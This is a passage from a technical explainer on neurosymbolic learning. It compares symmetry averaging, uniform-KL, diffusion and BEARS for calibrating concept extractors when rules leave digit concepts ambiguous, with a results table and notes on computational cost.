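For the driving rule, $G$ contains the six ways to permute the three "stop" scenes. If the network gives "red light only" a probability of 0.97 and the clear road 0.03, averaging gives each "stop" scene about 0.32 and leaves the clear road at 0.03. The total probability of "stop" is still 0.97. If the permutations are correct, averaging never changes the label predictions, so it cannot lower label accuracy.

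A network that gave "pedestrian only" 0.97 would end up with the same output. When the permutations can turn any scene into any other scene with the same label, only the label's probability affects the result. An ordinary classifier with no concept layer could supply that probability, and the rules would supply the rest. The method correctly represents what the labels do not determine, but it discards anything else the extractor has learned about the concepts.

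The method also assumes that permutations describe the ambiguity, which is not always true when a network reads digits separately. In MNIST-Half, the first shortcut maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and the second maps both 1 and 3 to 1, so neither is a permutation of the digits. The only permutation that preserves the training sums is the one that changes nothing, so the method would leave an overconfident network as it was.

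One could instead permute whole pairs of digits with the same sum. The method would then divide its confidence between (0, 1) and (1, 0), even though the training data determine both digits. It would also include (1, 4) among the possible readings of 2 + 3, although no label-preserving reading produces it. For this task, the method would either miss the ambiguity or report ambiguity that does not exist. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf say that the calculation is exact only for symmetries of the task, and suggest ensembles or more expressive models for other cases.

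### The methods compared

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested the three methods and uniform-KL on their single-digit task, in which the labels determine only the digit 0. Splitting confidence evenly within each of the two undetermined groups (1 and 2; 3, 4 and 5) gives an average entropy of about 0.94.

| Method | Networks | Training epochs | Label accuracy | ECE on 0 | ECE on undetermined digits | Entropy on undetermined digits |
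|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.588 | 0.05 |
| Symmetry averaging | 1 | 4 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.94 |
| Uniform-KL | 1 | 4 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.94 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.96 |
| Diffusion, longer training | 1 | 40 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.93 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.102 | 0.91 |
| BEARS, strong pressure to differ | 5 | 20 | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.185 | 1.65 |

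The ordinarily trained network was confident about every digit, although it was often wrong about the undetermined ones. All the other methods except the last version of BEARS were confident about the 0 and unsure about the undetermined digits. Their entropies were close to the target, so these methods differ less in practice than in ECE. With strong pressure to differ, BEARS became unsure about nearly everything, which ruined its predictions of the determined digit and of the labels.

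The comparison favours symmetry averaging, which was given the correct permutations, and uniform-KL, which was given the correct groups of digits. BEARS and diffusion used the rules only to predict labels. The version of BEARS tested differed from the original by comparing each new extractor only with earlier ones and omitting the scaling of the extra terms.

On the parity task, diffusion had an ECE of 0.060, compared with 0.013 for symmetry averaging. Two of its 20 runs also had not learned to predict the label after 100 epochs, whereas symmetry averaging leaves the original network's label predictions unchanged.

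BEARS requires the least knowledge about where the ambiguity lies, but it needs more computation and careful tuning. In the 2024 experiments, training the fifth extractor on MNIST-Half took 0.073 seconds per batch, compared with 0.011 for a network trained alone, and the extractors have to be trained in sequence. On the same digits, the best weight for the difference term was 0.1 for Logic Tensor Networks and 5 for the Semantic Loss. If the weight is too low, the extractors tend to learn the same shortcut, which a designer can detect from their lack of disagreement. If it is too high, they fit the labels badly, which a designer can detect from the labels alone.

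Diffusion needs only one network and no list of symmetries, but Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tried 21 configurations for each task and drew 1,000 samples per image to estimate its confidence. Symmetry averaging needs no extra training, but it requires finding the permutations and averaging over them. Software exists for the first step. The second step, as written, becomes impractical when the number of permutations grows factorially.

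In August 2026, Mashkova and colleagues applied BEARS and diffusion to ontologies, which are formal vocabularies such as those biologists and hospitals use to classify genes and diseases. BEARS identified the hidden concepts more accurately, but diffusion was better calibrated when the rules left those concepts ambiguous. The calibration result agrees with the digit experiment, though the two comparisons are not fully independent because Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also co-wrote the ontology study.
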